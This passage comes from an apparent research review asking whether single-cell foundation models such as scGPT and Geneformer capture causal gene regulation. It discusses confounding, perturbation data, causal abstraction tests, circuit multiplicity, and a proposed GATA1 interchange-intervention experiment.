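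Measurements over time can help too, since causes precede effects. But *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* notes that sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't follow one cell's RNA over time. "Pseudotime" methods instead arrange different cells in a plausible order. *A dynamical perspective* (Maizels, 2024) reviews these methods and considers whether better time resolution would be enough to capture causal relationships. Better resolution alone would not always be enough, because a hidden regulator that acts on A an hour before it acts on B would make A look like the cause of B.

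Data from several environments can reveal the direction of a causal link without a designed intervention. Suppose that in a second tissue, some extra signal raises A's variance from 1 to 4. If A drives B, a regression of B on A still has a slope of 0.8. If B drives A, the slope falls to 0.8/4 = 0.2, because most of A's variation is now unrelated to B. A cell atlas covers dozens of tissues, so this method could be useful for Geneformer and scGPT, but it assumes that the link itself is the same in both tissues. Tejada-Lapuerta and colleagues suggest that many mechanisms may change between cell types, and possibly also which genes regulate which.

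Finally, prior knowledge can help. If A encodes a transcription factor with a binding site in accessible DNA near B, and B encodes a structural protein, "A drives B" is much more plausible than the reverse. This doesn't rule out a shared regulator, because transcription factors often bind near genes without affecting them.

### What RNA leaves out

A signal from outside the cell may activate a transcription factor that is already present, which then switches on genes A and B. The factor's RNA level doesn't change, so in the data A and B look linked to each other and their true regulator looks irrelevant. Changes in chromatin, the packaging that makes DNA more or less accessible, can mislead in the same way.

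*Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) tested how much such hidden causes matter. It used model-X knockoffs, a statistical method meant to keep the share of false links below a chosen level while allowing for indirect regulation and non-linear effects. When the links were checked against ChIP data and other references, the share of false links was higher than the method reported, even after an adjustment for gaps in the references. The paper concludes that unmeasured confounding is a major reason.

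Perturb-seq avoids much of this because the experimenter decides which gene changes. *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* calls it the closest realistic approximation to a causal interpretation of expression data. But a knockdown of A that lowers B still doesn't show which proteins or chromatin changes carried the effect, so even a correct arrow from A to B leaves out the steps between them. As Tejada-Lapuerta and colleagues point out, the standard causal model also forbids feedback loops, in which A drives B and B drives A. Such loops are common in real gene networks.

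### Does the model learn the mechanism, and would a method find it?

Posner and colleagues recall an old example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the reverse. Only the height explains the shadow, but masked training rewards both calculations equally.

Adding perturbed cells to the training data increases the penalty for ignoring the mechanism, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that B drives A, that one training cell in a thousand has A forced to −2, and that the input marks these cells. A model that ignores the mark and always predicts B as 0.8A has an extra squared error of 1.6² = 2.56 on each marked cell. Averaged over all cells, this adds only 0.0026 to an error of about 0.36. Training may therefore barely reward a model for learning the mechanism, even when the data are sufficient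 to determine it.

Even if the model did learn direction, a method could fail to detect it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised. Only a magnet shows the difference. Similarly, a feature could have the same list of top genes in a model that has learned which gene is the regulator and in one that has not.

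Interpretability methods can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans seemed to show responses to photographs of people. The paper collects reports of probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches that produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends running every analysis on such a network as a control.

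### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines a faithful description. The definition requires a high-level causal model, which is a short algorithm with named variables, and a mapping from parts of the network's activations to those variables. An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result, tests whether the description is faithful.

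Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activations that supposedly hold the first sum from the second run into the first. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Repeating this for many pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

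$$\text{IIA} = \text{share of pairs } (b,s) \text{ with } N\big(b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big) = H\big(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $V$ is one of the algorithm's variables, and $Z$ is the activations mapped to $V$. For numerical outputs, the average distance between the two sides is more useful than exact agreement.

A variable rarely corresponds to a few whole neurons. Distributed alignment search learns an invertible transformation of the activations, keeping the network's weights frozen, and uses a block of the transformed numbers as $Z$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a transformed basis.

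The transformation has to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex transformation can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on a language model with random weights, which could not perform the task. Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids this problem, but the test then misses anything the network encodes non-linearly.

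### A test for one transcription factor

No published study appears to have tested a single-cell model this way for a transcription factor and its targets. GATA1, which developing red blood cells need, would be a reasonable factor to test because several of its targets are known. scGPT is more convenient than Geneformer because Geneformer ranks genes by expression, so changing one gene's value can shift the ranks of the others.

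The high-level model could have one internal variable, $R$, for GATA1's activity, which is 0 or 1. The predicted expression of gene $i$ is

$$y_i = c_i + w_i R$$

where $c_i$ depends on the rest of the cell and $w_i$ is zero unless GATA1 regulates the gene. The researcher picks pairs of cells of the same type and sequencing depth, one low in GATA1 and one high. In each, they hide the values of some GATA1 targets and of some "bystanders", genes that are just as co-expressed with GATA1 but have no GATA1 binding nearby. Half of the genes serve to find a linear direction for $R$, and the other half to test it.

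Suppose scGPT predicts 2.0 for both a target and a bystander in the low cell, and 3.5 for both in the high cell. The researcher copies $R$ from the high cell into the low one. If $R$ represents GATA1's activity, the target should rise to 3.5 and the bystander should stay at 2.0. If both rise, $R$ more likely represents how far the cell has developed into a red blood cell, and calling it "GATA1" would be too specific. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would also have pecked a scarlet one.

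Passing this test would establish a fact about scGPT. To test whether the same equation also describes the cell, researchers would have to map $R$ to the GATA1 protein and $y_i$ to measured RNA, then knock down GATA1 in living cells of that type. RNA from the genes with the largest $w_i$ should fall most, and RNA from the bystanders should hardly change. Researchers would have to measure the RNA early, before the loss of GATA1 alters the cell's development and changes the bystanders' expression too. An algorithm would describe a mechanism shared by the model and the cell only if it predicted the effects of both the swaps in the model and the knockdowns in the cell.

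### When several circuits fit equally well

More than one description can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the output perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

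The problem was worse in wider networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four tasks.

For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be almost equally faithful to one behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for such alternatives in trained language models by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. They were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If the same holds for single-cell models, alternative circuits are likely to be common there, because a masked gene usually has many plausible answers. Finding one faithful circuit would then be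 weaker evidence of the cell's mechanism.

Some of the multiplicity is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing an internal variable's coordinates or adding a variable that does nothing gives a formally different circuit that is just as faithful. Some of it may be noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that circuits from the same model can change a lot when researchers resample the data, but warns that this instability doesn't rule out a unique circuit.

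Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a more substantial reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked about as well on the other frequencies as on its own. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable. The same procedure can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers that the team had trained to use two separate rules.

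This doesn't settle the matter for other tasks, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. The scoring method also affects how good a circuit looks. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, rather than only those in the circuit, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

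Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for editing scGPT's output. A biologist needs more, but not necessarily a unique circuit. If two circuits send the same information from GATA1 to its targets through different heads, they imply the same arrows between genes, so the difference doesn't matter. But if one circuit runs directly from GATA1 to a target and the other goes through a third gene, they imply different experiments. It would therefore make sense to translate every circuit that fits the model's behavior into predictions about genes, and to trust only the predictions they share until a further intervention rules some of the circuits out.

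### Training on perturbation data

Perturbation training addresses the first condition because knockdowns distinguish between rival mechanisms. It also addresses the second if perturbed cells have enough weight in the loss. The evidence that it helps comes from predictions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that knockdown data from another cell line improved predictions more than embeddings pretrained on cell atlases did, but benchmark scores for models trained on perturbations are mixed.

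Better predictions don't show that a model's internals have become more like the cell's mechanism. In the simulated network of 128 genes, the model's gene-to-gene relevance scores were still only modestly better than chance at finding direct links after perturbation training. Nobody appears to have traced a single-cell model's circuits before and after perturbation training to see whether they come to match the effects of new knockdowns better. Estimates of those effects are also often unreliable because, as Tejada-Lapuerta and colleagues note, most datasets have only a few cells for each of the vast majority of perturbations.

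### Building in regulatory structure

Another option is to give the model a regulatory network, or at least the form of one. This prior knowledge narrows down the mechanisms that fit the data. It also makes the fifth condition easier to meet, because the model's variables stand for genes from the start.

CellOracle has some of the best evidence. Kamimoto, Stringa and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting cell identity via network inference and in silico gene perturbation*, inferred CellOracle's gene networks from several kinds of single-cell data and used them to simulate changes in transcription factors. Although the method uses only unperturbed cells, it reproduced reported effects in mouse and human blood development and in zebrafish embryos. This is consistent with the example of genes A and B, because CellOracle combines correlations with evidence about where transcription factors can bind,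 which supplies the direction of regulation.

SCCVAE combines a deep network with an explicit causal structure to predict the effects of gene knockdowns that weren't in its training data. According to the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *Predictable perturbations* (2026), the model can simulate new experiments and reveal groups of genes that work together. The center's own researchers built SCCVAE, so independent tests would be useful.

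The drawback of building a known network into the model is that researchers can't count an arrow they put in as a discovery. A wrong arrow may survive training if the rest of the model learns to compensate for it. One check is to scramble the built-in network and retrain. If the predictions are just as good, the original structure wasn't improving them, and its agreement with biology isn't evidence of what the model learned.

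### Choosing features by cell type

Kendiukhov chose the source features for the first traced circuits by how well they were annotated, which favours well-studied processes. Choosing features active in a particular cell type would reduce this bias and might reveal neglected regulatory features. This addresses only the third condition, because no selection method can recover what the model never learned.

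The evidence for it is indirect and weak. Kendiukhov reports that scoring gene pairs within cell states improved the recovery of TRRUST links in brain tissue by up to 1.85 times, but the study's supplement gives that figure for a simulation. A separate test on Geneformer's attention in brain cells found only a small gain. In one of the study's control experiments, which used correlation scores and a fixed number of kidney cells, agreement with TRRUST instead improved when the mixture of cells was more varied. No study seems to have traced circuits from features chosen by cell type and from features chosen by annotation, then compared both with knockdowns.

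Selecting features by cell type could also worsen the main confound. A feature that distinguishes T cells from other cells will tend to be active on genes that T cells express in common, such as GATA3 and CD3E, whether or not one regulates the other. It would probably be better to look within a single cell type for features whose strength follows a transcription factor's level from cell to cell, after accounting for sequencing depth and cell-cycle stage. These features would still only be correlated with the factor, but differences between cell types could no longer explain the correlation.
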